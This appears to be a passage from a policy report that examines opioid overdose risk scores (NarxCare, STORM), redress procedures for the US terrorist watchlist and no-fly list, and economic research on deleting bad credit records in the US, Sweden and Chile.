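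The evidence about the underlying databases is firmer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has said that information from them has led clinicians to dismiss patients from their practices. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, cite research in which some providers used the data to justify refusing treatment. McElfresh and colleagues expect clinicians to use a score built from the same data in the same way. That's a reasonable guess, but the research didn't measure the score's effect.

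Buonora and colleagues report that studies have linked a higher risk of overdose to forced tapering, in which a doctor cuts the dose against the patient's wishes, and to abandonment by a doctor. If a falsely high score leads a doctor to do either, it could help cause the kind of overdose it was meant to warn of. These associations may not be causal, since doctors may be more likely to cut off patients who were already at higher risk.

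The strongest claim comes from *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article about the scores, which says they coerce clinicians into tapering or stopping prescriptions and abandoning patients. The article opens with an imaginary case in which the system flags a veteran with bowel disease and her doctor then stops her medicine.

A causal study would have to separate the score's effect from everything else that was making doctors cautious. Prescribing was falling anyway, and doctors feared investigation by the Drug Enforcement Administration. A doctor who refuses a patient with a score of 650 might have refused her after reading the list of prescriptions, since the score only summarises that list. Researchers could compare states before and after they switched NarxCare on, or similar patients in pharmacies with and without it. But McElfresh and colleagues found in 2023 that nobody had evaluated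 the Overdose Risk Score's effect on patients. Zack and Skryabin's September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, still describes prescription-database scores as incompletely validated.

The benefits are just as unproven, though plausible. In one of Bamboo Health's examples, an 81-year-old woman arrives with a head injury after a fall, and her scores show that she takes both opioids and sedatives. The doctor can then ask whether the medicines made her fall or whether she is in withdrawal. A score that prompts this question in a busy emergency department is useful. In a product sheet from Bamboo Health (2022), one physician says that no other tool added to the hospital's record system has had as much impact. Although this is marketing, it is also testimony and deserves about as much weight as the patients' stories.

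### A high score that leads to a case review

The Veterans Health Administration uses an opioid risk score differently. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates a patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event. The developers tested it on 1,135,601 patients, almost everyone who had received an opioid prescription from the agency in 2010. STORM's dashboard shows the risk as a percentage, with the factors behind it and the precautions that guidelines suggest for that patient.

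When a patient is in the highest tier, the veterans' service is supposed to have a team from several disciplines review the case. The team checks the prescriptions, coordinates the patient's care and considers measures such as supplying naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. NarxCare, by comparison, gives its users a number and a warning not to rely on it alone.

The service also tested the programme with a randomised design, which has never been done for NarxCare. Zack and Skryabin report that the evaluations suggest benefits where review was mandatory, including signs of lower mortality in some analyses, but that the effects on particular serious adverse events varied. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because a drop in deaths is hard to interpret without a consistent drop in the events the programme targets. The reviews might have helped in broader ways, such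 as by getting sick patients more attention, or the drop might partly be chance.

The evaluations tested the score and the review together, so any benefit may come more from the review than from the score's accuracy. McElfresh and colleagues note that STORM's developers had updated it only once, with data from 2014 and 2015, and that it predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white. But a false positive in this system should lead to nothing worse for the patient than an unnecessary review.

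### The dispute over inputs

Critics have long suspected that NarxCare uses more than prescriptions. *Dosing Discrimination* says that Bamboo Health concedes gathering court records and histories of crime and sexual trauma. The suspicion has a basis in the company's own publications. Axios found that the company, then called Appriss Health, had described criminal history, health records and medical claims as data that NarxCare could potentially evaluate. According to Buonora and colleagues, state user manuals as recent as May 2020 said that the platform would add other sources. Appriss also had a criminal-justice information business, which it sold in 2021.

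Bamboo Health responds that neither NarxCare nor any part of it has ever contained criminal, medical-claims, sexual-assault or health-record data, and that it doesn't use race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method. All the information comes from the prescription database, with one small exception. The company told Axios that four states had asked it to include other information, such as a patient's past overdoses. According to Bamboo Health's documentation, such indicators do not affect the scores.

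The present evidence favors the company. Its old documents described what the software might use, and the ten inputs it has since published include nothing about crime or trauma. Buonora and colleagues reply, correctly, that outsiders can't check this, and the company's own literature gave them reason to ask. However, poor or disabled patients may still score differently from others even if the software leaves out payment method and disability. A patient with no regular doctor will accumulate prescribers, which the score counts.

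### Prediction and the FDA petition

Bamboo Health says the Overdose Risk Score doesn't predict overdoses, but in 2022 the company's product sheet listed the scores under the heading "predictive risk scores". The wording matters because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Zack and Skryabin explain that software for clinicians is generally exempt from device regulation only if, among other conditions, it supports the clinician's decision without directing it and lets the clinician check the basis for a recommendation. Wang and colleagues add that, under FDA guidance, software that gives a risk score for a disease is a device.

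In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and remove it from the market. The company replied that the law expressly exempts NarxCare because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers decide. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist who has evaluated prescription databases, told Axios that this was "splitting hairs". McElfresh and colleagues point to user guides that recommended specific actions for certain score ranges, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that NarxCare makes no clinical recommendations.

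The claim that the score isn't predictive is true only in the narrow sense that the number isn't a probability that a given patient will die. Bamboo Health fitted the formula to past deaths and advertises how well it picks out people who died, and a doctor who sees a high "overdose risk score" will naturally take it as a forecast. The company also warns that the score must never be the sole justification for a refusal, but a cautious doctor can nearly always satisfy that rule on paper by naming a second reason.

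Axios expected the FDA to respond by late October 2023. Whatever the agency told the petitioners, the petition had not brought NarxCare under device regulation by February 2026, when Wang and colleagues wrote that such tools still bypassed premarket review. The FDA can take years to give a final answer. Its list of device petitions includes one about an implanted nerve stimulator that arrived in 2006 and has a last reply date in 2020. FDA action might also conflict with state law, a lawyer told Axios, since the states run the databases and often require clinicians to consult them.

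### Correcting a record

Patients can't look up their own scores in NarxCare, which Bamboo Health says only state-authorised users can open. They can ask the state's database administrator for a copy of the prescription data behind the scores, and they or a provider can ask the administrator to correct any errors. The copy won't necessarily show how the entries affected the score. To calculate a Narx Score themselves, patients would need the state's ranking tables as well as the published method.

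A correction in the database should also update the patient's scores, because the software calculates them from the most current data there. It won't change copies that were already downloaded or sent elsewhere. Users can download a patient's report as a PDF or a spreadsheet, and a hospital's system can receive the scores and display them in its own records. A doctor who has already written "high risk" in a patient's notes would have to change that separately.

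Correcting a record doesn't help patients whose records are already accurate, such as cancer patients who see many specialists. Bamboo Health advises anyone who believes a provider has wrongly denied them medicine to talk to the provider, or to contact the database administrator or the state medical board. But the provider has already refused, and the administrator manages the data and doesn't prescribe. The medical board can discipline doctors, but it is a slow route to a prescription for someone in pain now.

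## How do people get onto the no-fly list, and how do they get off it?

Travellers usually can't find out whether the US government has them on a list, whereas patients can at least ask the state for the prescription data behind a score. The no-fly list is part of the terrorist watchlist, a database that the FBI runs with other agencies through the Threat Screening Center. Much of what the public knows about the watchlist comes from two reports published in 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, released its *Report on the Terrorist Watchlist* in January. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released *Terrorist Watchlist* in August.

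Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* discusses the findings of the board, which counted about 1.1 million people on the watchlist in August 2024. Fewer than 6,000 of them, or about 0.5%, were US persons, meaning citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents. The strongest safeguards, including the chance to ask for reasons, cover only US persons.

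### Nomination and export

A listing begins when an agency nominates someone. Nominations for suspected international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified evidence in its own database. Only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision in both cases.

The evidence must support a reasonable suspicion that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been in the past, or intends to be. Preparing for terrorism or aiding it also counts. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than police must meet to make an arrest. For the no-fly list, the person must also pose one of four kinds of threat, which Judge Karen Henderson listed in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling: terrorism against an aircraft, domestic terrorism against the homeland, international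 terrorism against a US government facility abroad, or any violent terrorist act that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

GAO sets out the parts of the watchlist and what can happen to US persons in each:

| Part of the watchlist | Who is on it | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and pose one of the four threats | Can't board flights to, from or over the United States |
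| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria, which are secret | Enhanced airport screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | May be the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard but don't qualify for the No Fly or Selectee Lists | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
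| Watchlist exceptions | People connected with suspected terrorists who don't meet the standard themselves | Citizens may lose access to faster airport screening; permanent residents may face extra immigration checks |

The Center sends different parts of the watchlist to different agencies. The State Department uses it for visas and passports, and other agencies use it for immigration benefits, security clearances, transport workers' credentials and background checks on firearm buyers. Police can come across a listing during a traffic stop. The FBI tells them to approach the person with caution, call the Center, and not reveal that the person may be on the list.

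A listing doesn't automatically disqualify anyone from these benefits, but someone can still lose a job because of it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025), Saadiq Long said the government had denied him a credential he needed to work as a truck driver. A federal appeals court ruled that this was enough of an injury for him to challenge his place on the watchlist. It also revived his claims about the no-fly list, although he was no longer on it.

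GAO found that in cases like this, someone who loses a credential can appeal to the agency that refused it, but that agency doesn't control the watchlist. GAO recommended that the Center write procedures for gathering new information and rechecking the person's listing when they appeal. Without those procedures, the agency may reconsider the credential without anyone rechecking the listing.

### Mistaken matches

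When screeners think they have found someone on the watchlist, they can refer the encounter to the Center. The oversight board reported that in 41% of referred encounters, the person was not a match. The Center's check catches these mistakes, but only after the traveller has been delayed.

In such cases, agencies create a second record to cancel out the false match rather than delete the original, which may be accurate about somebody else. Customs and Border Protection, which checks people at the border, adds an override so that its officers won't pull the traveller aside again. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, puts the traveller on its Cleared List. The traveller can then enter a seven-digit redress number when booking a flight.

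This should work at the airport as long as the traveller enters the number correctly every time. An innocent person has to keep doing so permanently, though this is a small chore compared with missing flights. The override and the Cleared List also belong to particular agencies, so presumably neither helps when a police officer looks up the same name.

### When a listing goes out of date

GAO describes several ways a US person can wrongly stay on the watchlist. The evidence may turn out to be false, or an agency may have copied an innocent traveller's details into a suspect's record. The person's circumstances may also have changed, for instance if they have broken off contact with a suspected terrorist. If the FBI investigates someone and finds no link to terrorism, it is supposed to close the case and ask the Center to remove them.

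No listing has an expiry date. The oversight board found that the rules call for current information but don't precisely define "current", and that there is no fixed schedule for reviewing the whole list. Nominating agencies are supposed to review their US-person listings every year, and the Threat Screening Center's practice is to check those listings every six months. But GAO had to recommend that the National Counterterrorism Center develop a process for its annual review, and that the Threat Screening Center start monitoring whether it kept to its six-month schedule. A listing apparently stays in force if a review is missed, whereas a review-or-lapse rule would end it.

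The reasons for a listing can go back many years, as they did for Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent. In 2012, when he was 16 or 17, FBI agents questioned him after he flew from Pakistan to the United States. They asked about his contacts and activities in Pakistan since 2008, when he was 12 or 13. In 2019, Emirates refused to let him board a flight to the US. The government eventually told him that it was concerned about his association with a known terrorist organisation and about his "candor" in the 2012 interview, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026).

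When he received these reasons in January 2022, the interview was almost ten years old. Khalid argued that there was no current evidence against him, but the government also relied on secret material, which may have been more recent.

### The stages of redress

A traveller who has had trouble can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs for the Department of Homeland Security. DHS expects about 26,000 requests a year, and the online form took about half an hour in a small DHS test. The Center then checks whether the applicant is on the watchlist. Around 98% of applicants have no connection with it. They may have been selected for a random search, for example.

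If the applicant is on the watchlist, the Center and the nominating agency review the evidence again. They can remove the person, move them to a less restrictive part of the list, or leave the listing unchanged. DHS TRIP then sends the applicant a letter. For most listed people the process ends there, and they may not learn whether they were on the watchlist, because the government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny a listing.

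US persons who were refused boarding because of the no-fly list can go on to a second stage. TSA confirms that they are on the list and, if they ask, sends an unclassified summary of the reasons when it can. They can reply with their own evidence. The Center reviews the reply and either removes them from the list or recommends to TSA that they stay on it.

In the third stage, the head of TSA decides whether to follow that recommendation, remove the person, or send the case back to the Center with questions. The oversight board reported that, as of April 2024, no third-stage decision had removed or downgraded anyone. That isn't strong evidence that the head of TSA approves recommendations automatically, because very few people get this far. GAO counted one third-stage appeal by a US person between December 2021 and September 2023. The Center can also remove people during the second stage,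 so the most persuasive cases may never reach the third.

Khalid's case gives a better reason to doubt that the third stage provides a real second opinion. The D.C. Circuit noted that the TSA head's analysis closely followed the Center's recommendation. Judge Cornelia Pillard, dissenting from Henderson's opinion, wrote that the Center doesn't routinely give TSA its whole file. An official who sees mostly the Center's conclusions and the traveller's reply would struggle to find a mistake in the underlying intelligence.

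The process can also be slow. More than two years passed between Khalid's refused flight and the letter giving him reasons, though he may have taken some of that time to apply and ask for the reasons. He replied in March 2022, and TSA issued its final order in June. During the 22 months that GAO examined, nine US persons asked why they were on the no-fly list, and eight of their cases were still open at the end. GAO recommended that the agencies set overall time limits for redress, which they had not yet done.

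### What happens to those who apply

During the same 22 months, US persons sent DHS TRIP about 20,000 inquiries, of which 289 concerned the watchlist. GAO found that 171 of these (59%) led to no change, while 88 (31%) led to the applicant's removal from the watchlist. Another 21 applicants (7%) had been mistaken for someone on the watchlist, and nine (3%) were moved to a less restrictive part of it.

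Excluding the 21 mistaken matches, 88 of 268 listed applicants, or about a third, came off the watchlist altogether. That is a lot, given that agencies are supposed to check these records at least once a year. It suggests the routine reviews miss things, although applicants may also have supplied information the agencies didn't have.

The 268 applicants may not be typical of listed Americans, so their results don't show that a third of all listed Americans shouldn't be on the list. They were fewer than one in twenty of the US persons listed in 2024, if the board's count was close to 6,000, and they were people who thought it worth applying. For fiscal years 2017 to 2023, the oversight board counted 373 removals from 2,332 inquiries, or 16%. The more recent rate is higher, but that isn't necessarily a sign of improvement, because the two sets of figures may cover different kinds of applicants.

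A removal during redress also doesn't show that the applicant's evidence caused it. In the first stage, applicants don't know what the government suspects them of, so they can do little more than prove who they are and describe what happened at the airport. But applying makes officials reopen the file, and they may find that it no longer meets the standard. Some of these people might have come off at the next routine review anyway. To measure the effect of applying, researchers would have to compare applicants with similar people on the list who hadn't applied.

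Suing can prompt the same kind of check. If someone who has applied to DHS TRIP about a listing then sues, the Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that might affect the person's status. According to GAO, people may come off the watchlist as a result, which would be before a judge had ruled on anything.

An applicant's own evidence seems to have mattered in at least one case. The government told a man named Tarhuni that it was concerned about the nature and purpose of his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government removed him from the no-fly list, citing information that included his submissions. Tarhuni had dates and a place to address, whereas Khalid could do little except deny the suspicion against him, because he knew only that it involved an association with some unnamed organisation.

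A decision to make no change is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the evidence is good or that the same agencies reread the same file and repeated their mistake.

### What the courts have decided

An FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim on the no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes, and she won her case in 2014. Someone in her position today still couldn't use the second and third stages of redress, which are open only to US persons. Even if an American received a summary of reasons, it might not reveal such a mistake, because officials would prepare it from the file that contained the error.

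Before 2015, the letter at the end of the process never told anyone whether they were on the no-fly list. In another lawsuit, *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal district court in Oregon held that this system violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The government then added the later stages, in which American travellers can receive confirmation of their status and a summary of the reasons.

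The government took Yonas Fikre off the no-fly list while he was suing over his placement on it. It argued that the removal had ended his case, and declared that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this wasn't enough to end the case, because the declaration left open whether the government might list him again if he did the same things in future. Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh added, in a separate opinion that is not part of the holding, that the government need not always disclose classified information to show that such a case is over.

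Fikre's victory allowed his case to continue but did not settle whether he had belonged on the list. Removal from the list can still end some challenges. Pillard cited a 2025 D.C. Circuit ruling in which the court had nothing left to decide about TSA's earlier order because the Center had removed the traveller.

On April 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit decided two cases brought by Khalid. In the first, against TSA, a unanimous panel upheld his place on the no-fly list. The court had already held in earlier cases that Americans have no fundamental right to travel by airplane, and that DHS TRIP provides adequate procedure given the government's interest in security. The judges read the secret part of the record in private and concluded that TSA had adequate justification. They didn't decide his claim that the listing burdened his religion by obstructing a pilgrimage to Mecca, because he had no concrete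 travel plans that the listing would affect.

The court reasoned that Khalid could still travel by other means. This isn't much of an alternative for someone who lives in Pakistan and has family ties in the United States. He would have to fly to a country bordering the United States, avoiding US airspace, and then cross by land, where officers could search him and his phone because of the wider watchlist.

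The same three judges split on the second case, which was against the officials responsible for the watchlist. Khalid wanted a district court to order his removal from the whole watchlist, which would automatically have taken him off the no-fly list too. But TSA had ordered that he stay on the no-fly list, and by law only an appeals court can set aside a TSA order. Henderson, writing for herself and one colleague, held that the district court therefore couldn't help him while that order was in effect, and that he would first have to defeat it in the appeals court. When that court reviews a TSA order, it has no power over the Center, so even if he won there, he would have to bring another case to get off the wider watchlist.

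Pillard, who had written the unanimous opinion in the first case, dissented in the second. She argued that the Center makes the listing decisions and holds more evidence than TSA, so a district court could examine the Center's decision without repeating the appeals court's work. She thought it perverse to block review of the main decision to protect a one-off order by another agency. Her argument about the agencies' roles is persuasive, but the majority's holding is the law in that circuit.

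The dispute may matter less in practice. Pillard pointed out that the Center reviews US persons' listings twice a year and each new decision replaces the old one. In her view, Khalid could already bring a new suit over his current listing, as long as he didn't apply to DHS TRIP again and receive another TSA order. The majority agreed that he could immediately challenge a newer watchlist decision that didn't involve the old order, but refused to consider any newer decision in this case. The odd result is that someone who follows the redress process to the end can temporarily lose the chance to challenge the wider listing in court.

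### Secrecy and notice

The government says that revealing someone's status could expose its sources and methods, and that a real suspect might change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. The secrecy works only if it also covers innocent people. If DHS TRIP told every unlisted applicant they were not on the watchlist, anyone who received a vaguer letter would know they were on it. Someone planning an attack could then apply to find out whether the government suspected them.

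This argument is strong for people who are on the wider watchlist and don't know it. It is much weaker for the no-fly list, because the airline's refusal has already alerted the traveller. Since 2015 the government has confirmed the status of US persons who were refused boarding, so it can evidently give some notice and still run the list.

Giving reasons for a listing is harder than confirming it. Khalid believed the government had probably relied on statements by his estranged mother, which he called inherently unreliable. If he was right, giving him the reasons would have exposed a source, but he would also have been the person best able to explain why that source might be wrong. The judges could read the secret file, but nobody on Khalid's side could see it to dispute its contents. In Ibrahim's case, the mistake came to light only when her lawyers questioned the FBI agent under oath.

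Tarhuni's case suggests that the government can sometimes be specific. If officials told US persons on the no-fly list when and where the suspicious conduct took place, those people would often have something to respond to. Officials could still withhold these details when they would identify an informant. There is a weaker case for telling people on the wider watchlist about an investigation they haven't noticed.

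The oversight board was divided over notice and secrecy, and one member, Beth Williams, dissented from its Recommendation 7. The Trump administration dismissed all three Democrats on the board soon after the report came out (Hendrix, *Watching the Watchers*, 2025). By April 2026, Williams was the only member left (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

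GAO's proposals are mostly more modest. Many of the 24 recommendations it made to seven agencies in March 2025 ask only that an agency set a deadline or monitor whether it meets one. All seven agencies agreed with the recommendations addressed to them. By August 2025, GAO had closed one, after the intelligence office at Homeland Security took steps to monitor how long it spent on redress inquiries. The other 23 were still open, but five months is a short time for interagency reform, so this doesn't show that the agencies were refusing to act. In late 2025, DHS reported that TSA had revised its customer satisfaction surveys for redress applicants in response to GAO. That addresses part of what GAO asked for, but it doesn't set a time limit for deciding whether someone can fly.

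## What happens when bad credit records are deleted on schedule?

Almost every bad entry in an American credit report has an expiry date, unlike a listing on the terrorist watchlist. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years, and most other adverse items, such as late payments and debts in collection, after seven. The date depends on the calendar, not on the person's current finances. So if someone's access to credit suddenly improves when a flag disappears, the flag was probably what had limited it. Economists have used this to measure how expiry affects flagged people and other borrowers.

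### What disappears, and when

Most Americans who go bankrupt use one of two procedures. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, they give up whatever they own above an exempt amount, and the court cancels most of their debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets and repay part of what they owe over three to five years. The law lets credit bureaus report both kinds of bankruptcy for ten years, but the three national bureaus choose to drop Chapter 13 cases after seven (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016, *Bad Credit, No Problem?*). Most bad entries last three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and fifteen in Brazil.

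The unpaid debts behind a Chapter 7 bankruptcy drop off a credit report by the seventh year, and the bankruptcy itself drops off in the tenth. After that, a lender who orders a report doesn't see the bankruptcy, and the scoring formula doesn't use it. But the law applies only to credit bureaus. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that a lender could apparently still refuse a former customer over a twelve-year-old bankruptcy in its own files.

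### Credit comes back

Musto followed about 44,000 people who had a Chapter 7 bankruptcy on their Experian credit reports in July 1994, and compared how their scores changed in the tenth year, when the bankruptcy was deleted, with how they changed in other years. The people with the best scores before deletion ranked just below the middle of the general population, and after deletion they overtook another 19% of people who had never been bankrupt. Deletion made no perceptible difference for people in the bottom tenth.

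Deleting bankruptcy records led to roughly one extra credit card for every four people within the tenth year, and nearly one for every two in the year after, among those whose credit scores were medium or high compared with other former bankrupts. Those with low scores gained little.

So expiry mainly helps people whose old flag is the worst thing left on their record. To get there, they have to borrow and repay while the flag is still on it, which is possible in credit because some lenders accept bankrupt customers. Musto cites research finding that 16% of bankrupt people had a new credit relationship within a year of filing, and 53% within five years.

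Flags for smaller failures seem to work the same way. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, studied charge-offs, debts a lender has written off as unlikely to be repaid. Credit scores rose by about 15 points in the year after a charge-off was removed from a borrower's record, and credit card limits rose by roughly 20%.

### Do people then default?

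Musto's longer-run results are the main evidence against deletion. The boost to scores disappeared within a year. After 18 months, former bankrupts scored about ten points lower than predicted from their original scores, which had included the flag. Among the people Musto had followed since 1994, those who lost their flags were also more likely to be behind on a payment by September 1997, and owed about $8,200 more than predicted. Musto calls this "market efficiency in reverse", meaning that lenders who no longer knew about the bankruptcy lent too much, and some of the borrowers got into financial difficulty.

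Musto measured the long-run effect by comparing former bankrupts with people who had similar scores but had never been bankrupt. If former bankrupts tend to do worse than their scores predict even while the flag is visible, this comparison would give much the same results even if deletion had no effect. The month-by-month figures come from a second dataset with only 96 people who lost a flag, and two years after deletion their shortfall was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

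Dobbie and colleagues had a better comparison group. They compared Chapter 13 bankruptcy filers, who lose their flags seven years after filing, with Chapter 7 filers, who keep theirs for ten. The two groups' credit had followed almost identical paths until the seventh year, so a gap that opens then is probably due to the deletion. In a sample of about 300,000 people, deletion immediately raised credit scores by nine points, from an average of 594. After three years, it had raised credit card limits by $1,328, or nearly half, and card balances by $781. The share of people with a mortgage rose by two percentage points within a year, but only among those who lost their flags between 2008 and 2011, when lenders had become much stricter.

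Over the three years they could observe, they saw no sign of the later fall in scores that Musto found. But the deleted flags still helped predict who would miss payments. People whose bankruptcy record had recently been deleted were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than others with similar credit scores. About 19% of people who had never filed for bankruptcy fell behind. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points, on a base of 11.7%.

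Deletion therefore hides a real risk from lenders. Some of these borrowers would have missed payments on whatever credit they could get, even if their records had stayed. Musto's stronger claim, that deletion also leads people into defaults they would otherwise have avoided, is plausible but much less certain.

### Jobs in the United States

Employers also buy credit reports, but without the score. To see whether an old bankruptcy keeps people out of work, Dobbie and colleagues linked court records to the tax records of about 3.5 million people. Their main estimate was that deletion had raised employment by 0.2 percentage points after three years. They could rule out gains of more than 0.4 points in employment or 0.4% in earnings. The results were similarly small for minorities and in the weak job market after the 2008 financial crisis.

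Dobbie and colleagues' explanation is that an old bankruptcy predicts almost nothing about how someone will do at work. Among people on similar starting wages in the same industry, those with a recently deleted flag were about as likely as others to be in the same job three years later. Many employers also check credit late in hiring. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbie and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of the employers who ran credit checks did so after making a job offer, and only 2% at the first screening. But employers might not admit to screening people out this way.

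*The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Employment, Earnings and Entrepreneurship* (Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole, 2016) matched credit reports to employment records from 11 states. After bad credit records were deleted, more people moved into self-employment, but the number leaving it rose by almost the same amount, so the total didn't change. Formal employment rose by about 0.3%. People who found formal jobs after deletion were more likely to work at large firms, which run more credit checks.

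*The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Self-Employment and Entrepreneurship* (Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole, 2021), the later version of their study, focuses on new businesses. After the flag was removed, self-employed people were more likely to start hiring employees, and owners of firms with employees borrowed about $40,000 more. Here the flag seems to have mattered because it kept people from getting credit, regardless of how employers viewed it.

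Herkenhoff and colleagues also criticise Dobbie and colleagues for working out the deletion dates from court filings. Bureaus often delete a flag somewhat earlier or later than expected, and errors in the dates make a real effect look smaller. The criticism is fair but changes little, because where the two studies measure the same thing, Herkenhoff and colleagues' estimates fall within Dobbie and colleagues' margins of error. Both find that deletion has little effect on average employment. They disagree about the extra movement between jobs, which Dobbie and colleagues say appears only with some statistical methods.

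### Jobs in Sweden

The Swedish results are very different. Until 2003, Swedish credit registries deleted missed payments on the last day of the third calendar year after the default. From October 2003, after a computer upgrade, they deleted each one exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore carried a flag for three years and eight months, compared with three years for someone who defaulted in February 2001. For people who defaulted in the last three months of the year, the period was the same under both rules.

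Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used this accident to study people who had borrowed from pawnbrokers. They compared the 2000 defaulters with the 2001 defaulters and checked whether the gap was bigger for people who had defaulted early in the year. Those who lost their flags sooner were about three percentage points more likely to be employed that year. An extra year with a flag cost a person about $1,000 in wages, four times what it cost them in lost credit.

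The evidence also suggests that employers were reacting to the flag directly. Swedish banks can see how many payments someone has missed, but employers see only a mark, which is the same for one missed payment as for ten. After the marks were deleted, only people with many missed payments got more credit, but employment rose by a similar amount for people with many and people with few. It looks as if banks had already recognised that people with few missed payments were safer borrowers, while employers had treated everyone with the mark alike.

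Dobbie and colleagues think deletion matters for jobs in Sweden but not in the United States because financial trouble is so much rarer in Sweden. Under 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and a similar share on other loans, while about 21% of American households were late on debt payments. An employer may read much more into a flag that appears on one applicant in a hundred than into one that appears on one in five.

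The flags also differed in age and kind. Swedish employers could no longer see missed payments from about three years before, whereas the American studies concern bankruptcies that were at least seven years old, which employers may already have been discounting. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Dobbie and colleagues also found no effect when 11 states restricted employers' credit checks, and those restrictions hid newer flags too. The Swedish study also followed pawnshop customers, who are often on the edge of the job market and have few other ways to show an employer that they are reliable, so a prominent mark on their credit report probably hurts them more than it would hurt someone with a long work history.

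### What deletion does to other borrowers

When a lender can no longer tell who has defaulted, it has to treat former defaulters and similar-looking people alike. Economists call this pooling. Suppose 100 people look the same apart from their credit histories. Eighty have never defaulted, and each has a 5% chance of failing to repay a one-year loan. The other 20 have defaulted before, and their chance is 25%. A lender that loses the whole loan when someone fails to repay, and has no other costs, breaks even at this interest rate:

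rate = chance of default / (1 − chance of default)

With full records, the lender charges the first group 5.3% and the second 33.3%. After deletion, all 100 applicants look identical to the lender, with an average risk of 9%, so it charges them all 9.9%. The former defaulters pay much less than before, and the people who never defaulted pay nearly twice as much.

Some of the safer people will then decide not to borrow. If half of the safer group drops out, the average risk among the remaining borrowers rises to 11.7% and the break-even rate to 13.2%, which may drive out more of the safer ones. Total lending can fall, even though deletion helped the people it was meant to help.

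Something like this happened in Chile in February 2012, when a law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in unpaid debts. This wiped the records of some 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. According to press reports, lawmakers wanted to help people whom the 2010 earthquake had pushed into financial trouble. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2017) used the records of every bank borrower in the country and found that defaulters' borrowing rose by 46% relative to that of non-defaulters.

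That figure combines gains for defaulters with losses for everyone else, so it doesn't show whether lending grew. To separate the two, Liberman and colleagues trained one algorithm to predict defaults with the deleted records and another without them. For 61% of borrowers, the predicted risk was higher without the records. Most of these borrowers had no recorded default but otherwise resembled defaulters, and they tended to be poorer and to borrow small amounts.

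People whose predicted risk rose after the deletion borrowed 6.4% less, while those whose predicted risk fell borrowed nearly 12% more. Since the first group was larger, total borrowing across both groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months, and poorer borrowers lost proportionally more. The typical interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to about 31%, but rates on large loans didn't change. Three years later, almost as many people had defaults on record as before the law.

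These figures cover only banks, and department stores lend to more Chileans than banks do. The figures also depend on the assumption that the deletion didn't affect people whose predicted risk stayed the same. Liberman and colleagues tested this by comparing such people just above and below the 2.5 million peso limit, and found no difference in their borrowing.

Chile's law was also much more drastic than scheduled expiry, because it deleted all small defaults at once, including ones from a few weeks earlier. A milder example is the 2017 removal of public records other than bankruptcies from American credit reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. As in Chile, people who resembled the beneficiaries were worse off. Among people who had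 never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common.

*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that deleting bankruptcy flags benefits former bankrupts substantially and reduces total welfare only modestly. This estimate seems more relevant to routine expiry than the Chilean result, because few borrowers lose a flag at any one time and the information is old.

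### When forgetting can pay for itself

Deletion might even make borrowers as a whole better off. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) models people who borrow repeatedly to fund risky projects. In the model, lenders can't see which borrowers are naturally riskier or how hard each one works to make a project succeed.

In this model, forgetting has two opposite effects. Before a default, it weakens the incentive to work hard, because failure will do borrowers less harm in the end. After a default, it gives them a better reputation to protect, and so a reason to work hard that they would lack if lenders had written them off. In the 2007 version of the paper, Elul and Gottardi show that the best law includes some forgetting if borrowers care enough about the future and projects run with little effort aren't too wasteful.

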